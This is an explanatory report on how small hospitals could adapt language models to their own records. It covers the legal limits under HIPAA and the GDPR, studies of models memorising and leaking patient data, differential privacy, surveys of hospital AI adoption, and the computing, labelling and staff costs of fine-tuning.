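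*Performance of DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT 4o, and ChatGPT o1*, a study of a Chinese health professionals' exam, seems to suggest the opposite. It reports that using ChatGPT cost 21 times as much as using DeepSeek R1. But it compares DeepSeek's price per token with part of a monthly ChatGPT subscription, which costs the same no matter how few questions the user asks. The DeepSeek price is also for a rented service, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of running the model in a hospital.

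### DeepSeek on records from ten Chinese hospitals

By May 2025, more than 820 hospitals in China had deployed DeepSeek, according to *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, November 2026). The study tested DeepSeek and OpenAI models on patient records from ten hospitals. Each model read the admission note without the doctors' diagnosis and had to give a complete diagnosis.

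DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o, used through Microsoft's Copilot, each got 30 of 47 cases fully right, or 64%. DeepSeek-V3 got 60%, and GPT-4o in Copilot without reasoning had the lowest score, 45%. The differences among the seven systems were not statistically significant, and with 47 cases a gap of ten points could easily be due to chance. Most answers that weren't fully right were partly right, usually because the model left out one of the patient's conditions or was more specific than the evidence allowed.

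The article also reports hallucination rates from 39% for the Copilot reasoning model to 73% for DeepSeek-V3. These are the shares of references that did not exist when the researchers told the models to write texts supporting dubious health claims, with two references each. They are not rates of invented facts about patients. The reviewing doctors attributed every completely wrong diagnosis to faulty inference, not hallucination.

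The results are some evidence that an open-weight model could match the closed models of early 2025 on real notes, although Yang and colleagues translated the notes into English first. The results apply less directly to the hospitals that have installed DeepSeek themselves, because the group used the company's online service, which runs the full model. A hospital with a few ordinary graphics cards would have to install a much smaller model.

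## What privacy law lets a hospital do with patient records: HIPAA and the GDPR

A hospital that can't run a large model on its own computers has to send its text to a company that can, and privacy law treats patients' records more strictly than most other data. In the United States the main law is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. In the European Union it is the GDPR, the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018.

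Doctors at a hospital with 40 beds, two IT staff and no lawyer might want a language model to draft discharge letters. They could paste a patient's notes into an outside model, upload 20,000 old letters to fine-tune one, or train an open-weight model on site and give a copy to a neighbouring hospital. The privacy rules for these options depend on whether the hospital is in Ohio, where HIPAA applies, or in Bavaria, where the GDPR does.

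### Asking an outside model about one patient

HIPAA protects information about a person's health, care or payment for care if it identifies the person or could reasonably do so. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2012), published by the office of the US health department that enforces HIPAA, defines a company that handles this information for a hospital as a "business associate". The Ohio hospital may not give a business associate such information without a written contract, called a business associate agreement. A doctor who pastes a named patient's notes into a free public chatbot therefore breaks the law, even if nobody at the company ever reads them.

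With an agreement in place, the hospital can lawfully send the same question. It does not need the patient's consent, because HIPAA allows disclosure for treatment. The agreement must limit what the company does with the notes and require it to protect them, report breaches and, where feasible, return or destroy them when the contract ends. The hospital must also assess the security risks and control which staff have access.

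OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all sign such agreements for some of their business services, but not for their free chatbots. This makes it possible to use their models on identifiable patient notes, as Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, mostly at Stanford and MIT, did in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026). They used a secure instance of GPT-5 that Stanford had approved for protected health information. But Stanford has specialists who can build and approve such a system, while the Ohio hospital has two IT staff.

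In Bavaria, Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and medical care by staff with a duty of secrecy. The hospital also needs a legal ground under Article 6, such as a task in the public interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, repeats both requirements in a footnote to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

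The Bavarian hospital then needs a contract with the model company, usually a written assessment of the risks to patients, and a lawful way to transfer the data if it leaves Europe. Article 9 also lets each country add conditions for health data, so someone has to check German law too. These rules don't ban outside models, but complying with them takes several weeks of work by people the hospital doesn't employ.

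### Taking the identifiers out

HIPAA does not restrict what a hospital does with notes that no longer identify anyone. US hospitals can de-identify notes in two ways.

Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These identifiers include names, addresses, phone numbers, record numbers, photographs, all parts of dates except the year, and "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

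Suppose a note in Ohio reads: "Ada Whitlow, 91, of Millbrook, principal of the village school until 1995, admitted 3 March 2026 after a fall. Seen by Dr Patel." The hospital has to delete her name and the village, cut the date to 2026 and change her age to "90 or older". It may keep Dr Patel's name. Her old job is harder to handle, because software that looks for names and dates would probably leave it in, and many local readers would recognize her from it. The HHS Office for Civil Rights uses a similar example, a former president of the state university, and requires the hospital to remove the occupation.

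The other route is expert determination. Someone with experience in statistical methods for hiding identities decides that the risk of identification by the expected recipient is "very small", and documents the reasons. The law requires no particular degree. The hospital has to find and pay the expert, but the expert can let it keep details that Safe Harbor removes, such as the dates that show how fast a patient got worse, which may matter for training.

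Neither HIPAA route to de-identification reduces the risk of re-identification to zero, as the HHS Office for Civil Rights acknowledges. Jiang, Liu and colleagues argue in *Paradox of De-identification* (2026) that Safe Harbor suits tables of categories better than notes. Removing explicit identifiers from a note leaves other details that correlate with the patient's identity, such as a job or a family situation. Software also misses some explicit identifiers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) describes identifiers missed by both the software and the reference annotations researchers use to test it.

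The GDPR is stricter. Data counts as anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by any means "reasonably likely to be used". The GDPR has no list of items to delete, and a note that satisfies Safe Harbor could easily still be personal data. If the Bavarian hospital replaces each name with a code and keeps the key, the notes are still personal data.

### Uploading old letters to fine-tune a model

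When a hospital asks a model about Ada Whitlow, it does so to treat her. Fine-tuning a model on 20,000 old letters doesn't benefit most of the people in them, so the hospital needs a different justification for that use.

In Ohio, the hospital can probably treat the work as part of its own operations, which HIPAA allows without patients' permission, provided the agreement with the company covers the work. If the aim is research that others can build on, the hospital needs either the patients' authorisation or a waiver from a review board, such as the one Ronaghi and colleagues obtained. The company may not use identifiable letters to improve its own products, and it may de-identify them only if the agreement permits this.

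The agreement also has to cover the fine-tuning service. In 2025, OpenAI's agreement for its programming interface covered only services that could run without storing customers' data, which excluded fine-tuning because the training file has to stay on the company's servers. Anthropic did not sell fine-tuning through its own interface. But Shi and colleagues used a HIPAA-compliant fine-tuning service for their MedAdapter experiments. The terms change often, so a hospital should check that the list of covered services includes the word "fine-tuning" and not rely on a general promise of HIPAA compliance.

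For a Bavarian hospital, the GDPR's exception for medical care fits using a model to answer a question about one patient much better than training a model on patient records. To train a model, the hospital could ask thousands of former patients for explicit consent, or use the exception for scientific research, which depends on safeguards in EU or national law. A private hospital might choose "legitimate interest" as its legal basis under Article 6. The EDPB then requires that the interest be lawful, clear and real, that the processing be necessary, and that patients' rights not outweigh the interest.

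The hospital could find the second test, necessity, hard to meet. Processing is necessary only if no less intrusive method would achieve the same thing, and a regulator may ask why the hospital didn't write a better prompt or give the model a few invented letters as examples.

### Do the rules make outside models impractical?

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), the German group behind the DeFineMed models, write in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* that data protection rules "necessitate on-premise solutions" and make large outside services impractical. This is their main reason for improving small models. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), who built a system for reports on damaged medical devices, say more cautiously in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* that privacy considerations often require local models. They list institutions'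 and clients' own rules as well as regulation. The distinction matters because a hospital can change its own policy without a change in the law.

Doll and colleagues' claim is too strong as a statement of law. They cite no legal provision for it, and both HIPAA and the GDPR allow a hospital to send patient data to an outside company under contract. Running a model inside the hospital also does not by itself make its use compliant. The Bavarian hospital would avoid sending data abroad and contracting with a model company, but it would still need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR and, in most cases, a risk assessment.

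The claim is more reasonable as a description of a small German hospital's position. The hospital may have no one on staff who can judge whether a contract is adequate, and refusing is safer for the person who would have to sign it. But a standard contract now removes most of the legal obstacle to asking a model questions, more clearly in Ohio than in Bavaria. Training is harder to cover by contract, because a company can promise to delete the 20,000 letters but some of their content may remain in the model.

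### How a trained model can leak its records

Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each next token in the letters. The model can learn a pattern that thousands of letters share. No pattern predicts that one particular woman had an abortion in 2021, so the model can predict that sentence accurately only by storing something about her. Doctors make this more likely when they copy text from one note into the next, because the same private sentence then appears many times in the training data.

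Ronaghi and colleagues measured the effect with records much like those of a small hospital. They continued pretraining Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients from 192 small family practices across the United States. The notes still contained names, and the group trained the model on the full set three times. They then gave the model different amounts of information about a patient and had it write a clinical note.

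They looked for six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV and abortion. The AUROC in the table measures how well patients with a diagnosis could be distinguished from those without it. Guessing would score 50%. The table covers only the generated notes that mentioned the condition.

| What the person asking knows | Abortion | HIV | Average of six |
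|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 51% | 58% | 53% |
| The same, plus the name | 61% | 55% | 57% |
| The same, plus the name and some medications | 62% | 67% | 59% |
| Name, birth date, last visit, doctor and practice | 91% | 82% | 74% |

The last row lists roughly the details in an appointment reminder, so a husband, a flatmate or a billing clerk might know all of them. With those details, 96% of the generated notes contained at least one run of 30 tokens copied from that patient's records. These notes drew on an average of 2.8 visits.

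The model's predictions could have been based on age and sex alone, so the group also tested it on similar patients whose notes were not in its training data. With appointment details, the average AUROC was 22 points higher for patients in the training data than for the others, but with only public details there was no difference.

When the model stated that a patient had had an abortion, it was right 98% of the time. But half of the test patients had had one, compared with 7.8% of patients in the training data. A precision of 98% in an evenly split group means that the statement multiplies the odds by about 48. Starting from 7.8%, the probability would rise to

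$$\frac{48\times\frac{0.078}{0.922}}{1+48\times\frac{0.078}{0.922}}\approx 80\%$$

A jealous partner would be wrong about one time in five, which is hardly reassuring for the patient.

The leak was larger than it might be elsewhere because the researchers included only patients with at least one of the sensitive diagnoses, left the identifiers in and tested the model before any training as a chatbot. Of the copied tokens, 36% belonged to standard phrases such as "negative for chest pain", which reveal little. The experiment shows that serious leaks can happen, but the Ohio hospital can't use it to estimate how often its own model would leak.

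A model fine-tuned on a narrower task can also reproduce identifiers from its training records. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters to diagnose patients, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. One model, a version of Llama 3, put the right diagnosis first in 54.8% of test cases, up from 48.6%. But when the group prompted it with the beginnings of training records, it reproduced 3,192 identifiers: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

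That number overstates the breach under HIPAA. The group's example of a leaked name is a doctor who signed a report, and Safe Harbor allows a hospital to keep doctors' names, as well as years and ages up to 89. The group checked 200 outputs by hand and found 30 identifiers that its detection software had missed, but 23 of these were the patient's sex, which isn't on the HIPAA list. The same outputs contained 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of drug use or a father's death, which are more worrying. Deleting the 18 identifiers would leave many of these details in place.

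Stopping training early reduces copying somewhat. The other model's accuracy peaked after seven passes through the records, and over the next three passes accuracy fell while copying rose by about half. But copying had already increased by the third or fourth pass, when accuracy was still improving, so a hospital can't avoid it just by stopping when accuracy peaks.

Such a leak matters even if the model stays inside the hospital. The Ohio hospital's records system can stop a billing clerk from opening a psychiatric note. A model trained on all the notes has no such barrier, so the hospital would have to limit access to the model as strictly as to the most private record in its training data.

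### Giving the model to another hospital

Even if the Bavarian hospital trained its model lawfully, giving a neighbouring hospital a copy of the weights would also hand over patients' records if the model contains personal data.

The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about any person in the data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through questions, whether on purpose or by accident. A model does not meet this standard just because its weights are only numbers. Regulators decide case by case, and they should consider what outsiders could do with the weights, what else those outsiders might know about a patient, and how much time and money an attempt to obtain the data would take.

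Ronaghi and colleagues' model would almost certainly fail, because an appointment reminder takes no effort to obtain. A model trained on carefully cleaned notes might pass, but the hospital would need evidence. The group has released its testing code, and adapting it mainly requires a list of the hospital's standard phrases. A hospital with one good programmer could therefore run an audit, but a hospital with two IT staff who have no spare time could not.

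If the model is not anonymous, the neighbouring hospital should check, before using it, that the first hospital trained it lawfully. If the model is anonymous, the European Data Protection Board considers that the GDPR does not apply to its operation, as long as its operation involves no personal data, even if the original training was unlawful. The GDPR still protects the notes of the neighbour's own patients when its doctors type them into the model.

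The HHS guidance on de-identification dates from 2012 and doesn't deal with trained models. The HHS Office for Civil Rights also notes that such guidance lacks the force of law. If the hospital in Ohio trains only on properly de-identified notes, it has a strong case for sharing the model freely. If it trains on identifiable notes and the model can produce a name next to a diagnosis, the weights would probably count as protected health information. The hospital could still let the neighbour use the model under a suitable agreement, but publishing the weights would be reckless.

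### What differential privacy promises and costs

Differential privacy is a way of training that limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Take two sets of records, $D$ and $D'$, that differ only in that one of them includes Ada Whitlow's letter. A training method $M$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

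The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less the model can reveal about her letter. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. To meet this condition, the software works out how each record would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total before updating the model.

The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, which is its great advantage over deleting names. But its strength depends on $\varepsilon$. If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a letter was in the training data, and we ignore $\delta$, then $\varepsilon=2$ guarantees only that access to the model can't raise this estimate above 88%. With $\varepsilon=6$, the limit is 99.8%. These are worst cases, and real attacks are usually much less successful.

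In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) compared ordinary LoRA with three differentially private methods for training 1-billion-parameter models to assign diagnosis codes to intensive care discharge summaries. They used 44,778 summaries and the 50 most common codes. At the strictest privacy setting, $\varepsilon=2$, the best private method was to add noise while training the small model directly. At the looser settings, training two larger models privately and having the small one learn from their output worked better.

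| Privacy | Best F1 score | Training time for that method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 3 hours |
| $\varepsilon=6$ | 33% | 38 to 49 hours |
| $\varepsilon=4$ | 29% | 38 to 49 hours |
| $\varepsilon=2$ | 26% | 5 to 10 hours |

The private models scored between a third and a half lower. An attack that tried to tell whether a summary had been in the training data did no better than guessing against them. Its AUROC against the model without added privacy was 57%, so on average there was little leakage to remove. However, a few patients could still be much more exposed than the average suggests. These models also only output codes, and a model that writes letters could reveal information in many more ways.

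The formal guarantee also covers one summary, not one patient. For someone with three admissions, $\varepsilon=6$ becomes 18, which promises almost nothing.

*PrivMedChat* (2026) reports a much smaller loss for a medical chatbot. The best privately fine-tuned version did not differ statistically significantly from an ordinarily fine-tuned one on two measures of similarity to reference answers. But such measures can give a high score to a fluent answer that names the wrong drug, whereas a diagnosis code is marked right or wrong. The loss probably depends heavily on the task, and a hospital would have to measure it on its own task.

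Small hospitals are at a disadvantage here too. The noise does not shrink when a hospital has fewer records, so it obscures more of what the model could learn from them. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) notes that private fine-tuning generally needs large datasets and large batches. Training without the noise is also a problem for small hospitals, because models trained on small groups of patients often memorise more, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026). Several hospitals could get more data by training a model together without moving their records, but the shared model could still memorise some of that data.

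### Changes under way in Europe

On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a position on amending the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the changes as a simplification. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would state that developers may process personal data without consent to build and run AI, on the ground of legitimate interest. Many companies already rely on this ground, but the legality of doing so is disputed. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) argues that the plan would weaken data protection.

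Legitimate interest would not be enough on its own for the Bavarian hospital, because it is a ground under Article 6 and health data also needs an exception under Article 9. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and add standards for replacing names with codes. That would leave open the question of when a model is anonymous. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

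The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025, could matter more. Most of its rules on reusing health records for research and development apply from March 2029, and those for some kinds of data, including genetic data, from March 2031. A hospital, university or company will be able to apply to a national body for a permit to use records from many hospitals, and training AI is a permitted purpose. Patients can opt out of having their records reused this way.

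This would give a small hospital access to far more data than its own 20,000 letters, but the hospital would also have to prepare its own records for others to use. Permit holders must work inside a secure computing environment and may take out only results that contain no personal data. They could train a model like Ronaghi and colleagues' in that environment, but they would have to leave the model there.

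## What adaptation costs, and which hospitals can pay

Even when the law allows a hospital to train a model on its own records, the hospital must pay for the work. Some of the best evidence on which hospitals can afford AI comes from the American Hospital Association's yearly information technology survey. In 2024, 86% of US hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI built into their electronic health records, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

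Predictive AI calculates a risk or a category, such as the chance that an inpatient will develop sepsis or that an outpatient will miss an appointment. Some of it is ordinary statistics and need not involve a language model. Of the hospitals that used it, 80% got at least some of it from the company that sells their record system. The figures therefore mainly show who can buy and install a tool, which is easier than adapting one.

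### Who uses generative AI

Generative AI, which includes language models, has spread much faster. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals had it inside their record system in 2024. The share was 38.5% among hospitals in a health system and 16.3% among independent hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 61% of all hospitals had it inside their record system a year later. The paper's headline figure of 77% also counts tools outside the record system, which the 2024 figure leaves out.

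Most of these hospitals did not adapt a model themselves. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from an outside developer and 61% from their record vendor. Only 29% had developed any themselves, and Richwine and colleagues think this mostly means modifying a commercial model, for example by writing better prompts. The share that has fine-tuned a language model is probably much smaller than that.

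In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues fitted a regression to survey answers from 2,562 hospitals to estimate how much each hospital characteristic changes the probability of using predictive AI when the others stay the same. Richwine and colleagues did the same for 2025. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Characteristic | Predictive AI, 2023–2024 | Predictive AI, 2025 | Generative AI, 2025 |
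|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a multi-hospital system | +26.8 | +24.4 | +16.3 |
| Uses the leading record vendor | +20.6 | +21.0 | +20.2 |
| Large rather than small | +15.2 | +13.8 | +8.6 |
| In a metropolitan area | +4.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Operating margin in the top fifth | Not included | +12.9 | +10.6 |

Before adjustment, 83.8% of metropolitan hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 61.3% of the others. Rural hospitals are more often small, independent and on a less common record system, and in the regression these differences account for most of the gap. A rural hospital that belongs to a large chain can use the chain's software and staff.

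These associations don't show that joining a chain would lead a hospital to adopt AI. A hospital with spare money may find it easier to buy both the leading record system and the AI that goes with it. Only about half of hospitals answer the survey, and those that don't are more often small, independent and rural. Both groups of researchers weighted the answers to correct for this, but hospitals that don't answer a technology survey may still have less technology than similar hospitals that do.

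Hospitals that reported more clinical AI also spent more per bed. Liu (2026), in *Telehealth Scale and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Tiers Across Clinical and Operational Domains*, sorted hospitals by how much clinical AI they reported in 2024. The median hospital in the top group spent $1.82 million per bed on all its operations, compared with $1.31 million in the middle group. The bottom group's median was $1.08 million, but that group combines hospitals without clinical AI and hospitals that skipped the questions, so the comparison between the top two groups is more reliable.

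### Who tests a model on their own patients

A model that works in Boston may fail in a county with older patients and different record-keeping. In 2023, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias, as McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*. Hospitals that had more money and built their own models tested more. In 2024, independent hospitals were less likely than hospitals in health systems to have predictive AI, and only 41% of those using it had checked the accuracy of most or all of their models, compared with 76% of system hospitals.

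Everson and colleagues also compared hospitals' use of generative AI with whether they checked predictive models for accuracy, checked them for bias, and monitored them after installation. Among hospitals that did all three, 40% already used generative AI and another 40% planned to within a year. Among those that did only one, 61% already used it and 18% planned to. Hospitals that did all three may have taken longer to approve a new tool. Hospitals that did none were the least likely to have generative AI or plan to get it soon, so the results do not suggest that hospitals that never test are generally rushing to adopt it.

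Language models are also harder to test than risk scores. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with what happened to the patient, but a draft letter has no single correct version, so someone has to read it.

### How much memory fine-tuning needs

Fine-tuning takes far more memory than running a model, because the computer has to store several numbers for every weight it adjusts. One is the gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which a small change in the weight would change the error. The usual training software also keeps running averages of past gradients to decide how far to move each weight. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the memory adds up as follows:

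| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Total for 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The weight, at 16 bits | 2 | 14 GB |
| Its gradient | 2 | 14 GB |
| A more precise copy of the weight | 4 | 28 GB |
| Two running averages | 8 | 56 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

The computer also has to store activations, the intermediate results from each layer, which take more memory when the notes are long. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so full fine-tuning of even this small model needs at least two H100s.

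LoRA avoids most of this. A layer of the network multiplies its input, a list of numbers $x$, by a matrix of weights $W$. LoRA adds to the fixed $W$ the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W'=W+BA,\qquad W'x=Wx+B(Ax)$$

Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096. Training then adjusts

$$2\times 4{,}096\times 16=131{,}072$$

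numbers, or 0.8% of the original. $B$ starts out as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until training begins.

The saving limits what the model can learn, because $A$ reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16 and $B$ builds the whole correction from those 16. That is often enough to teach a model the layout of a hospital's letters or how the hospital assigns codes, since the model already has most of the language and medicine it needs. It may not be enough to teach a large body of new facts.

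The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 32 layers, each with four matrices of this size in the part that relates tokens to one another. Applying LoRA to all 128 matrices means training 16.8 million numbers, which take under 0.3 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. The fixed weights need no gradients or averages, so they take only 14 gigabytes.

Loading the fixed weights at 4 bits reduces the total again. In theory each parameter then takes half a byte, but *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* reports about 0.65 bytes in practice, or 4.6 gigabytes for this model. The software converts the weights back to 16 bits a few at a time as it needs them. The whole job then needs about 5 gigabytes plus activations, which a good gaming computer can handle.

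Larger models remain difficult to adapt. Full fine-tuning of a model with 235 billion parameters would take 3,760 gigabytes of memory, or 47 H100s' worth. With LoRA and 4-bit loading, the weights alone would take about 153 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of two H100s. Since larger models usually did better on Medmarks, a hospital that adapts a model small enough for its own computer may be starting from a weaker one.

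### What the computing costs

A hospital can rent processors by the hour instead of buying them, but prices have risen. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026). Without a long contract, an H100 in late 2026 costs about $2 to $12 an hour, with an estimated median of $3.39, according to *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), published by a company that rents out H100s.

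The table shows what three jobs would cost at two of these prices, treating every processor hour as an H100 hour. One job is the LoRA training on hospital notes by Gema and colleagues. Another is the training of BioMistral, a 7-billion-parameter medical model whose developers reported roughly 5,000 hours. The last is the training of NYU's Lang1-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, from scratch on 64 H100s for about 30 days.

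| Job | Processor hours | At $2 an hour | At $3.39 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on hospital notes | Under 24 | Under $50 | Under $85 |
| BioMistral | About 5,000 | $10,000 | $17,000 |
| Lang1-1B | About 46,000 | $92,000 | $156,000 |

In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, NYU estimates the cost of Lang1-1B at $180,000 and compares it to a routine computing upgrade for a large health system. It would be far from routine for a hospital with 40 beds. LoRA would cost that hospital less than $1,700, even if it had to repeat the training 20 times to find good settings. However, the hospital might have to pay more than the median price, because the cheapest companies may not sign a business associate agreement.

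Buying the hardware costs much more. Cliniques Universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, paid $400,000 for a server with eight H200s, newer chips with more memory, to run a 235-billion-parameter model for its doctors. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) say in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* that most hospitals could not afford this. Renting eight H100s day and night at $2.35 an hour each would cost $165,000 a year, so buying would take almost two and a half years to pay off, before counting electricity and repairs. A small hospital that trains a model for one day a month would never recover the money.

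The Brussels hospital also uses its server for billing codes, research and training other models. Griot and colleagues estimate that a hospital that only wants to run a smaller model could buy the hardware for under $50,000. They think such models now do about as well at many tasks that involve finding and summarising information, though they did not test this in their trial.

Even a large hospital may struggle to run a language model as well as a service it could rent. A German university hospital gave 322 staff access to a model on its own servers. Most survey respondents were happy with its speed and reliability, but *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* concludes that no single university hospital can compete with the servers of a company like OpenAI.

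### Labels, staff and upkeep

Doctors often have to label the examples used for fine-tuning. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* describes a system for sorting messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians each read all 1,280 messages used to develop the system and decided whether the message described a danger, what kind, and what the clinic should do. If each reading took two minutes and a physician's time cost $150 an hour, the labels would have cost about $19,000, more than 200 times the price of the LoRA training above.

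Some labels are free. At the University of Michigan, billing staff had already assigned codes to hundreds of thousands of notes. The hospital used these to train two small language models, one to recognise notes coded for chronic kidney disease and one for heart failure. Burns, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle*, compared them with GPT-4:

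| | Training notes | Accuracy of local model | Accuracy of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 149,702 | 95.1% | 89.0% |
| Heart failure | 94,965 | 94.7% | 75.4% |

GPT-4 had no training on Michigan's notes, and a current model would probably do better because GPT-4 is now several generations old. The result still shows what a hospital with a big archive can gain from a cheap model. A hospital with 20,000 old letters might have too few examples of each disease to repeat this result.

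Adaptation also requires skilled staff. Burns and colleagues put the payroll cost of one specialist at over $100,000 a year, and TechTarget's *The cost of AI in healthcare explained* estimates that even a small AI team could cost $500,000 in salaries. *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals* (Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis, 2025) found that only 14% of US hospitals had workers with AI skills.

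A model still needs work after installation because diseases, drugs and forms change, and a model trained on last year's notes can get worse without anyone noticing. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* describes how UW Health in Wisconsin reviews its AI tools every week. The article warns against counting this monitoring as a general computing cost, because a hospital may then assume that existing staff can absorb it without dropping other work.

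Here is a rough first-year budget for a small US hospital that fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA. The test compares the adapted model with the original on 380 cases each, the number needed to detect a fall in severe errors from 9% to 4%. The budget assumes three doctors read each answer, at the same speed and pay as for labeling.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 20 training runs | $1,700 |
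| 1,280 labelled examples | $19,000 |
| Reading 760 test answers | $11,000 |
| Hardware to run the model | Up to $50,000 |
| One specialist | $100,000 or more |

Training accounts for about 1% of the total. The specialist could spend part of the year on other projects, and a cheaper computer might be enough, but halving both costs would raise training's share only to about 2%. For this kind of adaptation, people and testing are now much bigger barriers than computing power. MedAdapter's small second model reduces the cost of training further but still needs labelled questions. Computing power is still a serious obstacle for a hospital that wants to train a model from scratch or run one of the largest open-weight models itself.

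### Is renting cheaper?

A commercial AI product costs a hospital about $10,000 to $100,000 a year, according to Burns and colleagues. For a single task, that is usually less than the budget above, but a hospital that rents a product still needs staff to support it. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic health system that gave more than 2,400 clinicians a tool that drafts notes and needed a team of ten to install it, train users and fix problems. At $100,000 each, the team would cost over $400 per clinician per year on top of any fee. A smaller hospital would need fewer people but would spread their cost over fewer clinicians.

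A hospital without skilled staff can also pay far too much for a rented model. Burns and colleagues calculated that replacing Michigan's billing models with GPT-4.1 would cost $4.6 million a year at 2025 prices. About 90% of that is for one task, for which they assumed that each of 2,200 notes a day would need 1,000 prompts, one for each group of codes. With one prompt per note and the same number of tokens in each prompt, that task would cost about $4,200 a year instead of $4.2 million. The real saving would be smaller because a reply covering every group would be longer, and accuracy might fall. In another study that Natarajan and colleagues cite, putting 50 questions about a note into one prompt cut the cost by up to 17 times.

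A hospital may give up more than the contract price. Some hospitals give a vendor rights to use their patients' data in return for a lower price, and the vendor can then train products on the data and sell them. A hospital can also become tied to one vendor if switching means rebuilding the way its staff work.

### Sharing the experts

If expertise is the scarce resource, hospitals could share it. In *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*, Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals with AI teams, universities and law firms help smaller hospitals choose, test and monitor AI tools. They want governments to fund this help before requiring every hospital to test AI locally. Otherwise, they argue, a hospital that can't afford the tests would have to give up the tools.

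The article's main precedent is the spread of electronic health records. From 2010, the US government paid for regional centres that gave small practices technical and legal help. By 2014, 89% of the practices that took part had adopted all or part of such a system, compared with 58% of the others. The practices that signed up were probably keener to adopt one to begin with, so the centres may have caused only some of the difference. The article also promotes the Health AI Partnership, which already runs a pilot network of this kind.

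Under this proposal, a model that performs well at the hospital giving advice may fail at the one receiving it. An outside team can supply the test method and the software, but doctors at the small hospital still have to judge whether the answers suit their patients. Sharing would therefore save most of the specialist's salary in the budget above but little of the $30,000 for doctors' reading time.

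The balance between computing and staff costs also depends on the country. Rented processors are priced in dollars, while salaries vary widely. Where an engineer earns $10,000 a year, a $50,000 computer would cost five times the engineer's annual salary, and hardware could again be the main barrier. Language can also add to the cost of a rented model. Natarajan and colleagues cite a comparison in which one of OpenAI's systems for splitting text into tokens produced 1.57 times as many for Spanish as for English. At the same price per token, a clinic in Lima would pay 57% more than one in Ohio to process the same note.

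## Training on medical text: NYU's Lang1 and Germany's DeFineMed

NYU Langone Health is one of the few health systems with the records, staff and computers to train a language model from scratch. In November 2025 its researchers described Lang1, which was trained partly on 180 million notes about 11.7 million patients. Doll and colleagues at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, made the DeFineMed models by continuing to pretrain open-weight models. They used German medical text collected from the public web, with no hospital records.

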